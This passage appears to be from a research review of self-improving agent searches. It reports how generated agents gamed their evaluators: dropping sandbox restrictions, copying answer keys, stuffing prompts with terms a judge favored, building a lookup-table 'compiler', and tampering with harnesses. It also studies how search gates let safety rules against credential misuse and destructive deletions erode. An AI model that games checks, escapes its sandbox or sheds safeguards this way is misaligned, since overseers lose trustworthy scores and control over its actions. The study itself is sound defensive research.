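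Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model removes a safety restriction. They gave the first improver a sandbox, which limits what the code under test can do, and had two models each write 10,000 independent revisions of the improver. They then searched the text of the revisions for two signs that code would run outside the sandbox.

| Model | Sandbox dropped | Sandbox dropped despite a warning |
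|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

A comment warning the model not to change the setting did not make the change less frequent, and the small increases could be due to chance. Some of the generated code included reasons for the change, such as efficiency. The test did not involve selection, so the figures measure only how often a model produces such an edit. At GPT-4's rate, a search that made 80 independent edits would have about a 29 percent chance of producing at least one that changed the setting. If code scored better outside the sandbox, one such edit might be enough for the search to start selecting for it.

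The scoring bug appeared in the puzzle about odd and even numbers of ones. The scoring program divided the number of correct predictions by the number of tests. One revision returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. When NumPy, the numerical library that did the counting, compares arrays of different shapes, it can check each prediction against every label, which inflates the count. The revision received an "accuracy" of more than 1,000 percent. That score is obviously wrong, but a similar bug that raised accuracy from 40 to 55 percent could easily be mistaken for a real improvement.

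### Finding the answers

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In early runs, the agents could open files, and their workspaces contained saved results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. The agents found these files and copied from them. On 47 contract tasks they scored 100 percent, but the same prompt scored 68.1 percent in a clean sandbox without tools. Across six test sets, runs with access to the files always scored 100 percent, while clean runs scored 35.3 to 88.9 percent.

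An error in the tests exposed the copying. One contract task wrongly required the agent to flag a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No agent would reach that answer by honestly reading the contract, so one that gave it had probably seen the answer key.

Agent search adds another way for answers to leak, because the proposer may legitimately see answers that the agent must not. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the proposer can read expected answers and validation scores, so the experimenters test each design from a fixed copy and remove the answers from its task files. They also check whether agents with web access looked up benchmark answers online. Xu added reference answers and grading tests to the environment only after the agent had finished.

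A proposer can also write what it knows about the tasks into the scaffold. Yu and colleagues call this the soft form of gaming, and they call editing the grader the hard form. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of the soft form, in which a 503-line scaffold solved every search task without calling its model.

### Pleasing a model judge

Many tasks have no test suite, so a language model grades the work. One of Wahi's judges compared an agent's explanation of a compliance problem with a human reviewer's and weighted certain terms heavily. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The new wording alone raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision in finding problems did not change.

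When a judge makes consistent errors, a search can select for designs that benefit from them. Random errors may also mislead a search, through lucky scores. One of Wahi's judges gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness because the code was conventional and well named. A human expert gave it 1 because it never released memory and would crash under sustained load. The judge also praised another program's error handling as defensive, though that program silently discarded every error. A search using this judge would favor tidy code over safe code, even if no proposer tried to deceive the judge.

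Wrong reference labels can mislead a search in the same way. In one case, a fault in loading the human reviews marked some contracts as compliant when the reviewer had said they were not. The judge therefore counted the agent's correct reports of missing tax clauses as errors, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This increased the agent's agreement with the labels but made it worse at reviewing contracts.

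Another loop revised the judge itself to bring its ratings of code, on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to reference ratings. One revision replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the scoring program could not read, so the program recorded every rating as a 3. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The gate promoted the placeholder rubric, and only a human review caught the problem.

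Wahi rewrote this judge's rubric over four rounds with no clear improvement. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. For most of the code, though, those ratings came from another model calibrated against human experts.

Wahi's examples show that these failures occur in practice, but not how common they are. The results come from single runs with one family of models, most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and the loops changed prompts rather than whole agents.

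### An audit of five systems

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for tampering in the published records of five systems. They count an edit as tampering if it breaks any of seven requirements. For example, a stored result must match what happened, a measurement must support the conclusion drawn from it, and no required item may be missing. They also label where in the loop the tampering occurs, such as running a design, scoring it or recording the result. The labels do not depend on intent or on whether the edit raised the score.

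To test possible auditors, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into real code changes from three of the systems. The two edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke a requirement. GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9 percent of the improper edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the proper ones. They chose Luna to audit the real records because it was accurate for its low cost.

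| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column is an average over runs. ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits its workspaces but does not redesign its own scaffold.

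Incomplete logs count as tampering in these figures even if they are honest mistakes, so the figures do not mean that most of the searches' edits were attempts to cheat. Meta Agent Search has the highest rate although its proposer can't change the scoring code, and the largest share of its findings (42 percent) concerns how the agents run. In Hyperagents, 59 percent of the findings concern evaluation. Since the main experiments kept the official evaluator out of the agents' reach, many of these edits presumably affected the agents' own scoring and analysis code.

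False alarms could also account for many of the findings. If the auditor wrongly flags 6.3 percent of proper edits, and its errors are independent, a round with ten proper edits has a 48 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure may be lower, because the test used proper edits designed to resemble tampering, and ordinary ones may look less suspicious. Differences between systems are hard to interpret, since a proposer that rewrites more code per round gives the auditor more to flag.

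### Gaming over a longer search

An earlier study by the company Weco AI, which *SpecBench* reprints in an appendix, measured how gaming changed as a search went on. An agent rewrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, for up to 100 steps on each of 43 tasks. The search used only a kernel's speed in isolation. A private test put the kernel into a full model and measured training speed. The study counted a result as gaming if the kernel ran faster in isolation but did not speed up training, or if the private test failed. By this measure, gaming rose from 26.4 percent at 10 steps to 57.8 percent at 100.

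That definition includes honest failures, such as a kernel that is faster alone but slower inside a larger program. Part of the rise also follows from how the search works. It keeps the best public score found so far, so the share of tasks with an apparent improvement can never fall. Gaming in this sense increases unless real improvements keep pace.

The researchers also tried having the model review its own search history for signs of gaming. When a review followed every new best score, the overall rate on kernels fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent. On ten algorithm-design problems, however, the same reviews raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent. (The overall rates on kernels are higher than the 57.8 percent at step 100, so the study presumably calculated them on a different basis.)

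This search optimized the kernels an agent wrote, and the exploits were in those kernels. The agent itself was the same at step 100 as at step 1. The study is good evidence that longer selection on a flawed measure favors solutions that exploit it, but it can't show whether redesigned agents become more inclined to game their evaluators. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, where the search redesigned the agents, they gamed their evaluators less as the search went on.

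### What descendants inherit

In the main *SpecBench* experiments, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler but instead produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected it over a genuine compiler from the same run, which had passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. This exploit exists only in the file Codex wrote. Later revisions of that file could keep the table, but the same agent would start its next task without it.

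An agent that remembers earlier tasks can reuse an exploit it found in one of them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. The experimenters had deliberately left a way to see the hidden word. Three models often needed several games to discover this exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again, even though neither the scaffold nor the weights had changed. In an agent search, saved notes about an exploit could also be passed on to the next design.

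An exploit in the scaffold affects every task the agent attempts, and every descendant starts with it. Agent 114's edit was in the main program file, so its children would also have lacked the markers. They would have kept the top score for avoiding invented calls whether their own edits made such calls rarer or more common. The score could no longer select for a real fix in that lineage, so any change in how often the model invented calls would be drift.

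There is some evidence in the audit that such edits last. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten rounds remained in the final best agents after 80 to 100 rounds. This doesn't show that selection favored them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent was six edits away from the first agent, and at the system's average rate of 1.18 findings per round, six edits would introduce about seven findings. The final best agents had only 3.5 on average, although that figure includes other runs.

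Whether an exploit spreads also depends on which designs it benefits. If an agent edits a scoring program that all designs share, and every score rises equally, the agent's descendants gain no advantage over their rivals. An exploit inside the agent's own scaffold does give its descendants an advantage, because rival designs don't contain it.

### Seeking an exploit or stumbling on one

Some exploits require a model that works out how to beat the evaluation. Others require only that an edit made for another reason happens to raise the score and that the search keeps it.

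The misshapen array in STOP and the emptied rubric are blind cases. Both look like ordinary programming errors, but the scoring program counted them as improvements. Programs that ignore their budgets can spread in the same way, since some will leave out a limit by chance and score higher.

The fake compiler is very unlikely to be an accident, because Codex ran the public test programs through an existing compiler, collected the outputs and built the table from them. At least one of the agents that copied answer keys also did so deliberately, since it stated the expected answer in its recorded reasoning and wrote that it would output it. In cases like these, the model finds the exploit and the search only has to keep the result.

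Language models also make blind variation more powerful. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studies people who use AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a model writes variations of a program and an evaluator selects among them. One user reported a program that defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Random edits to a program's text would almost never produce a working redefinition like that, but a model can write one whether or not it is trying to fool the evaluator. A second model reviewed the users' evaluators in advance and caught many common weaknesses, but exploits often appeared during the search anyway.

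The gain from wording could have arisen with or without the optimizer inferring what the judge favored. Wahi's optimizer worked from the judge's verdicts, and could have inferred from them which terms to use. But if prompts vary slightly in vocabulary and the judge rewards some words, selection over many rounds would also favor prompts containing those words, without any inference.

Agent 114 is harder to classify. It could not see the detector, and its edit looks like an attempt to tidy up the log, so the gaming may have been accidental. But it could tell from the instruction to leave the markers alone that they mattered. Gaming was more common when the checking functions were visible, which suggests that agents in some runs did use what they knew. Edits made without regard to the detector should be equally common whether or not the functions were visible.

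To separate seeking from selection, an experimenter could record every proposed edit before scoring it, with the checking code visible in some runs and hidden in others. More exploits among the proposals when the code is visible would be evidence of seeking. If exploits were more common among the designs the gate kept than among the proposals, selection would be responsible for the increase. STOP's sandbox test measured only proposals, and the audit didn't compare visible and hidden checks. The two causes also need different defenses, because hiding the checking code makes exploits harder to find deliberately but doesn't stop the gate from keeping one that arises by accident.

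## Held-out scoring and whether gains carry over

An agent that sees the score it will be judged on can work toward the score instead of the task. One defense is to show the agent one score while it works and use a different, hidden score for selection. Codex, for example, wrote a table of stored outputs in place of a C compiler. The table passed none of the hidden tests, so selecting on those tests would have discarded it.

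### Public scores and private grades

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by Dhruv Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, describes AIDE², a search built on this separation. It redesigns research agents, which edit a given piece of code to improve a given metric. Their tasks are training machine-learning models, solving optimization problems like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents.

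1. The agent writes a solution, sees its public score and writes another, until it has spent a fixed sum on model calls and on running its code.
2. It chooses one solution to hand in.
3. The search program scores that solution on private data and averages the results over all T tasks to get the agent's grade, g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_priv(x̂ₜ), where x̂ₜ is the solution agent a handed in for task t.
4. A proposer reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the code of the best one. The rewrite takes its place only if it gets a higher grade.

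The candidate agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The proposer was Weco's own production agent, which people had engineered over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The proposer stayed the same throughout the main run, so the new agents did not write their own successors, despite the paper's title.

Every agent has the same budget for a given task, so none can raise its grade by spending more. Held-out tasks alone don't prevent this, because extra model calls can raise scores on search tasks and held-out tasks alike, as Ding and colleagues point out in *Harness-Delta Attribution*. Unlike a cost penalty, a fixed budget doesn't reward an agent for giving up early, because unspent money earns nothing. It does favor cheaper steps, which leave money for more attempts. The final agent replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary. By the end of a run on two of the external benchmarks,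 its prompts were about one-fiftieth the size of the starting agent's.

The separation protects only one level of the search. The private scores decide which agents survive, so they are part of the search set, and the proposer can inspect the evaluation's output. Some of what the proposer learned ended up in the agents. The final agent's prompts remind the model that a private test it can't see will score its solutions. The agent also patches one task's scoring script, which had failed every test case whenever one crashed. That repair was legitimate, but an exploit in the same place could also have raised the grade, and the gate would have kept it.

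### Seven accepted rewrites

The proposer wrote 99 new versions in eight days. The gate accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, an average of about 0.011 per accepted version. The production agent scored 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so some acceptances may have been lucky, and the final grade is subject to the winner's curse. Two further runs accepted only two and four versions, and the paper doesn't report their grades.

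About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a gate that used public scores would have accepted them. Some of these reversals are probably noise, but they show that the public and held-out scores often ranked agents differently.

Stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the search. ALE-Bench consists of contest optimization problems, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of tasks in which agents improve research code. For WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem the search did not include. The table gives means and standard errors, and higher is better in every column.

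| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Best at step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Final agent, step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly beats the starting agent on the first three benchmarks. Its lead over the production agent is large on ALE-Bench, about one standard error on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. The weather result comes from only one task and three runs per agent. But both discovered agents found the same kind of improvement in every run, while the other two agents found a comparable one at most once. The two rewrites accepted after step 47 made a clear difference only on ALE-Bench.

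The FML-Bench runs had a limit of 100 steps instead of a dollar budget, so cheaper steps can't explain the gain there. However, five of the starting agent's 54 runs stopped early because its prompt grew longer than the model's limit, which may account for part of the gain.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the agent from step 47 was a better proposer than the production agent. Each served as proposer in three runs of 50 steps, and the average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The runs led by the step-47 agent reached their final level after about 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for the production agent. The step-47 agent may be a more efficient proposer, but three runs each are too few to establish that.

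### Gaming on unrelated tasks

The search had included no GPU kernels, so Srikanth and colleagues used them to test for evaluator gaming. As in Weco's earlier study, they compared each kernel's speed in isolation with its speed inside neural network training code. They counted a case as gaming if the kernel ran more than 2 percent faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. The starting agent gamed the evaluator in 55 percent of the 38 cases, the agent from step 47 in 39 percent, and the final agent in 32 percent. The production agent did so in 39 percent.

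These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 of the 38 cases. If the cases were independent, the 95 percent interval for the drop from the starting agent to the final agent would be about 2 to 45 percentage points. The final agent leads the production agent by three cases, which could easily be luck. Testing all the agents on the same cases should make the comparison more precise, but some cases may place the same kernel in different networks, so there may be fewer than 38 separate tests. The three searched agents also come from a single run, so another search might not have the same effect.

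Like the earlier study's definition, this one includes honest failures. An agent would also get a lower rate if it produced fewer kernels that ran faster in isolation.

Srikanth and colleagues say they can't identify which rewrites caused the fall. The reminder about private scoring is an obvious candidate, since it tells the model to prefer solutions that generalize. Another new feature penalized candidates far from the median of the best ones, and was meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution with a lucky score. When the researchers replayed this rule on the external benchmarks, they found it had never changed the agent's choice, so it probably contributed nothing.

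The private grade is another possible explanation. Agents got no credit for public gains that failed on private data, so the search selected for agents whose solutions hold up. Private grading may also have reduced gaming on kernels. Testing this would require a second search that differed only in selecting agents on their public scores, and no such run exists. Removing the reminder from the final agent and repeating the kernel test would take far fewer resources.

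### Shortcuts shared by a whole benchmark

Held-out tasks expose a scaffold that has memorized particular search tasks, but not one that relies on a quirk of the whole benchmark, because the held-out tasks have the same quirk. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Bad Genius* with OfficeQA, a set of questions about U.S. Treasury bulletins. Most of the questions mention a scale such as millions, and 95.2 percent of the unit statements in the bulletins come directly before a table. A scaffold that looks for units just above each table will also do well on held-out questions, but that method would fail on documents that put units elsewhere.

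Ding and colleagues found a similar case in mathematics. A searched scaffold correctly answered all 53 questions that contained a particular answer option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its held-out gain came more from this artifact than from any improvement in mathematical reasoning.

To separate the two kinds of gain, let G_rel be a scaffold's gain over the starting scaffold on the benchmark as released, and G₀ its gain once every shared shortcut is gone. Then

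G_rel = G₀ + Δ

where Δ is the part that depends on the shortcuts. The usual check subtracts the held-out gain from the gain on the search set. Since Δ raises both, it cancels out, and the check can come out clean however large Δ is.

No one has a complete list of a real benchmark's shortcuts, so G₀ can't be measured directly. Zhu and colleagues instead change how the benchmark presents its tasks, for instance the file layout or the format of search results, while keeping the questions, answers, evidence and scoring the same. If G_b is the gain under altered format b, the loss is

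Δ_b = G_rel − G_b

They compare gains and not raw scores because a new format may make the tasks harder for every scaffold.

Their system, CHASE, runs this test during the search. After each rewrite, a second model called the Challenger looks for a format change that destroys the new scaffold's gain. If automatic checks find that the tasks are still the same, and the loss also appears on fresh tasks, CHASE stores the altered format. In the OfficeQA experiment, later scaffolds could lose at most 5 points of their gain under any stored format.

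The first rewritten scaffold in that experiment gained 8.16 points on the search questions, but it scored 5.10 points below the starting scaffold when the Challenger changed the format of the search results. One of its instructions was to keep "an explicit unit for every operand", which looks like sound advice for any financial document, so a reviewer would have had little reason to suspect it. CHASE went back to the starting scaffold and later accepted a version that gained less, 4.08 points, but met the limit.

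Zhu and colleagues also built a synthetic benchmark, Syn-Ledger, with known shortcuts that they could remove. The table compares CHASE with HarnessEvolve, a search that checks its edits on held-out tasks. All figures are for 208 tasks that neither search had used.

| Scaffold | Score as released | Score without shortcuts | Gain as released | Gain without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 81.89% | 15.22% | – | – |
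| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% | 11.70 | 3.04 |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% | 5.29 | 23.08 |

An ordinary held-out comparison would have picked the HarnessEvolve scaffold, but most of its gain disappears without the shortcuts. Even the starting scaffold depended heavily on them. Because the shortcuts were included deliberately, the size of these drops is a poor guide to what would happen on real benchmarks.

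Zhu and colleagues changed the formatting of the bug reports and the order of fields in tool output on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 percentage points, and CHASE's from 11.43 to 10.48. The test had only 21 tasks with five attempts each, so out of 105 attempts, HarnessEvolve's extra successes fell from nine to four, and CHASE's from twelve to eleven. The 95 percent interval for CHASE's gain in the released format runs from 1.90 to 22.86 points. The comparison also favors CHASE, because its search had already used the altered format to choose a scaffold.

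HarnessEvolve scored highest on held-out questions from the original OfficeQA release, at 69.30 percent. A fairer test used a separate release with different documents, which neither CHASE nor HarnessEvolve had used in its search. On that test, CHASE scored 30.37 percent, the starting scaffold 27.04 percent and HarnessEvolve 24.07 percent.

Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on Δ, on the assumption that some combination of the stored changes removes every shortcut. Even if a single change does so, the bound includes a margin for sampling error of

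√(8 log(4m/α) / n)

where m is the number of stored formats including the original, n the number of tasks, and α twice the accepted chance that the bound fails. With m = 2 and α = 0.05, the margin for the 76 OfficeQA questions in the final test is 73 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 16,000 questions. At present the method is useful for finding shortcuts, but it can't certify that none remain.

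AIDE²'s private grade has the same limitation, since a shortcut that works on both a task's public and private data would raise both scores. AIDE²'s results on external benchmarks are more convincing because the tasks, format and scoring all changed.

### Moving a design to another model

A scaffold may also depend on the model that ran it during the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting and best agents with other models. The first row for each benchmark shows the model used to score agents during the search.

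| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both benchmarks that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gaining even more than the model used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold, which suggests that the scaffold, whose editing tool could only overwrite whole files, was limiting both models.

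On Polyglot, by contrast, little of the gain carried over to other models. The search more than doubled o3-mini's score, but the same scaffold added only 1.2 and 1.3 points for the Claude models, which had started out well ahead. The scaffold seems to have fixed problems in o3-mini that the Claude models mostly didn't have.

Later studies also found that gains can carry over to other models, though their size varies. *HarnessCompass* (2026) took a scaffold that a search had developed with GPT-5.4 and ran it unchanged on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of tasks solved rose from 70.0 to 73.8 percent, and on tasks outside the search set from 70.2 to 73.6 percent. Srikanth and colleagues ran their starting and final agents with three models and a larger budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, the final agent did better with all three, and Gemini 3 Flash in the final scaffold (1858) beat the much stronger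 Claude Fable 5 in the starting one (1796). On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 gained less than one standard error. Some of the ALE-Bench difference comes from a defect in the starting agent, 48 of whose runs at this budget ended when the prompt grew too long.

These are averages over benchmark tasks, and a scaffold that scores better with a new model may still cause harm that the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Moving a design to other tasks

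Some gains don't carry over even to new tasks from the same benchmark. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. On the test tasks, the chosen scaffold gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. Ding and colleagues also used separate tasks to choose the winner, in 16 settings, and this improved the held-out result in only some of them.

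The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did better, but unevenly. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, close to the 30.7 percent reached by searching on Polyglot directly. The best agent from the Polyglot search raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 percent. If that test used the same 200 tasks as the other SWE-bench comparisons, the gain is nine tasks and could be due to chance. One possible reason for the difference is that SWE-bench fixes can involve several files, while a Polyglot exercise mostly means writing one, so a search on SWE-bench rewards tools for finding and editing code that also help with the simpler exercises.

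Zhang and colleagues also ran a search that used only the Python tasks in Polyglot. Its best agent did about as well on the other languages as an agent from a search on all the languages, and much better than the starting agent. A scaffold that manages files and repeated attempts depends little on the particular language.

A search can prepare scaffolds for a new benchmark by storing general edits separately from benchmark-specific ones. Yu and colleagues do this in *Harmony Harness*, which loads only the general edits on a new benchmark. They moved scaffolds between BaxBench and SecRepoBench, which both require working, secure code, and compared their system with Meta-Harness, a search that doesn't separate the two kinds of edits.

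| Tested on | Starting scaffold | Meta-Harness | Harmony Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 42.9% | 39.3% | 57.1% |
| SecRepoBench | 46.7% | 36.7% | 70.0% |

The Meta-Harness scaffolds did worse than the baseline without search. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 28 and 30 tasks, so Harmony Harness's gains would be four and seven tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the division, but the two systems also search differently.

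Rules meant to block benchmark-specific edits don't guarantee transfer. *HarnessCompass* uses such a rule and reports gains on unseen tasks. But when Zhu and colleagues applied their own implementation of the method to OfficeQA, the resulting scaffold scored 64.04 percent on held-out questions, below the starting scaffold's 67.98. Some newer experiments make transfer the main test. *TransHarness* (2026), for example, develops scaffolds on an independent set of tasks and freezes them before testing them on two other benchmarks.

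Xu's experiments help explain why transfer is so uneven. On five benchmarks that the search had never used, GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold averaged 70.93 percent, compared with 58.46 for the 49-line starting scaffold. Nearly all of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching a large document collection, where the score rose from 34 to 90 percent. The starting scaffold had failed 65 of those tasks because a search returned more text than the model could accept. The new scaffold truncated long outputs, and the agent solved 57 of those 65 tasks. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 1.58 points, which could be chance. Removing an obstacle like this helps on benchmarks where it occurs, but an average over several benchmarks can hide how few of them have it.

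Further searching can also undo gains on earlier tasks. Xu continued the search for two more rounds on a new benchmark, Claw-Eval. To guard against losses, each round also included 20 tasks that the agent had solved before. The scaffold improved on Claw-Eval, but its score on GAIA2, one of the original benchmarks, fell from 47 to 38 percent. A rule from the last round made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible to complete, and none of the 20 old tasks in that round came from that category.

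## How safeguards that are not scored get lost

Rerunning GAIA2 exposed the rule that made some of its tasks impossible, because the rule lowered the score. But an agent can lose a safeguard without scoring lower on any test of task success. Xu names this as one of two risks of letting agents edit their scaffolds. The other is that they bypass the task to get the answers.

A search can lose a safeguard through selection or drift. In selection, the safeguard lowers task success, for instance by using up steps, so the gate accepts its deletion because of a real gain. In drift, the safeguard has no effect on task success, and noise determines whether the gate accepts the deletion. *Masked Erosion* (So et al.) studied both by deleting safeguards on purpose and recording which deletions each gate accepted.

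### Four rules against one mistake

In the main experiment, an agent works on AppWorld tasks using notes that contain login details for several apps. Some tasks include a trap, where the note for the relevant app holds another user's working credentials, which the task never requires. A program detects misuse by checking for calls that use the other user's access token after login and for any net change to that user's account. The starting scaffold has four rules against such misuse.

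- Owner labels: every note begins with the name of the user it belongs to.
- Match rule: the agent looks up its own user's credentials and uses those in a note only if they match.
- Account check: after logging in, the agent confirms that the account belongs to the person who made the request.
- General ban: the agent uses only the requester's credentials and never acts on anyone else's account.

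So and colleagues measured how often the agent misused credentials on trap tasks under all 16 combinations of these rules. The search used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and they later tried Qwen3-30B, a much weaker model.

| Rules in the scaffold | Misuse with DeepSeek | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Owner labels and at least two others | 0% | 0% |
| Owner labels and one other | 0% | 10.0–13.3% |
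| Owner labels only | 0% | 13.3% |
| Match rule, account check, general ban | 0.8% | 36.7% |
| Match rule, account check | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| Match rule, general ban | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| Match rule only | 0.8% | 60.0% |
| Account check, general ban | 5.8% | 33.3% |
| General ban only | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| None | 69.2% | 60.0% |

They call a scaffold *protected* if misuse is at most 5 percent. Its *margin* is the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected:

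m(T) = min |T \ T′|, over all subsets T′ of T with h(T′) > 0.05

Here T is the set of rules in the scaffold and h is the rate of misuse. With DeepSeek, the full set has a margin of 2. No single deletion exposes it to misuse, but deleting both the owner labels and the match rule raises misuse to 5.8 percent. A scaffold that has lost only the match rule still has three rules, but its margin is 1 because deleting the owner labels would be enough to expose it.

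The 5.8 percent figure is barely over the threshold, and part of it comes from how the program counts misuse. An agent that has logged in with the wrong credentials and then obeys the account check must read the other user's account, which the program records as misuse. If those reads are not counted, the account check is sufficient by itself and the full set has a margin of 3. According to So and colleagues, this changes none of their conclusions.

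A deletion is *masked* if the scaffold is protected both before and after it. For example, deleting the match rule from the full set is masked because the owner labels still prevent misuse. On separate tasks, new misuse, meaning that the edited scaffold misused credentials where its parent had not, occurred in 1.6 percent of cases when the deletion left the scaffold protected and in 42.2 percent when it did not. A gate that checks for new misuse on a batch with four trap tasks would therefore catch about 6 percent of masked deletions and 89 percent of the others. It would need about 200 trap tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting new misuse that occurs at a rate of 0.8 percent. Even then, it would measure only the small harm that the deletion causes now. Detecting the lost margin of protection requires a test that also removes another rule.

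### Deletions that pass by chance

On this scaffold, So and colleagues ran 27 search loops. In each of eight rounds, the program proposed deleting one of the remaining rules at random, and a gate compared the versions with and without that rule on 40 tasks, about four of them trap tasks. With DeepSeek, every deletion left the success rate nearly unchanged, so these loops mostly measure drift.

The greedy gate accepted 48 percent of the deletions, and five of its six loops ended unprotected, four of them with no rule left. The paired test accepted 4 percent, and none of its six loops ended unprotected. A single-run version of the two-group rule from *Self-Harness* fell in between, with two of six loops unprotected. Together, the three gates accepted 32 deletions that left the scaffold protected. The batches used for those decisions contained 114 trap tasks, and there was no task where the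 child misused a credential that its parent had left alone.

The greedy loops lost safeguards without gaining useful ability. Their final scaffolds solved 35.8 percent of ordinary held-out tasks, compared with 40.0 percent for the starting scaffold. However, the greedy gate accepted masked deletions more often than edits that changed nothing (63 versus 36 percent), so deleting a rule may have helped slightly on the search tasks.

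Another version of the greedy gate also rejected any child that newly misused a credential on a trap task in its batch. In one loop, this gate accepted the deletion of the account check, then the owner labels, then the general ban, and no new misuse appeared in any of the three batches. With only the match rule left, misuse on held-out trap tasks was 2.5 percent, still within the threshold.

The paired test slows this loss but does not stop it, because every round gives a masked deletion another chance to pass. According to calculations by So and colleagues, if the acceptance probabilities stayed constant, a loop with the paired test would have a 19 percent chance of being unprotected by round 64 and a 77 percent chance by round 200.

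Rules that do not overlap can also disappear unnoticed if each prevents a rare kind of harm. So and colleagues set four kinds of trap in OpsSim, a simulated operations service, with exactly one rule blocking each kind. Every deletion was therefore harmful, yet five of six loops lost protection under the greedy gate that also rejected visible harm. A batch held about four trap tasks, often none of the kind that the deleted rule had blocked. The paired test accepted none of 48 deletions in this setting, where the rules did not reduce task success.

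### Deletions that raise the score

The paired test protects a safeguard only if keeping it has little downside. In OpsSim, the agent receives tickets to clear stale cache or lock entries. On trap tickets, the notes suggest using a wildcard or administrator rights, which would also delete an entry still in use. Four rules guard against this by requiring the agent to stay within the ticket's scope, ask the owner before deleting, use administrator rights only after a permission error, and do a dry run before any wildcard deletion.

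When the agent could take only three steps, following these rules left too few steps for the work itself. DeepSeek solved 30 percent of ordinary tickets with all four rules and 100 percent with none. Seven of 12 loops with the paired test ended unprotected, compared with 11 of 12 with the greedy gate. For DeepSeek and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, asking the owner was the only rule sufficient by itself. When the program proposed removing that rule from the full set, the paired test accepted the change in 15 of 20 cases.

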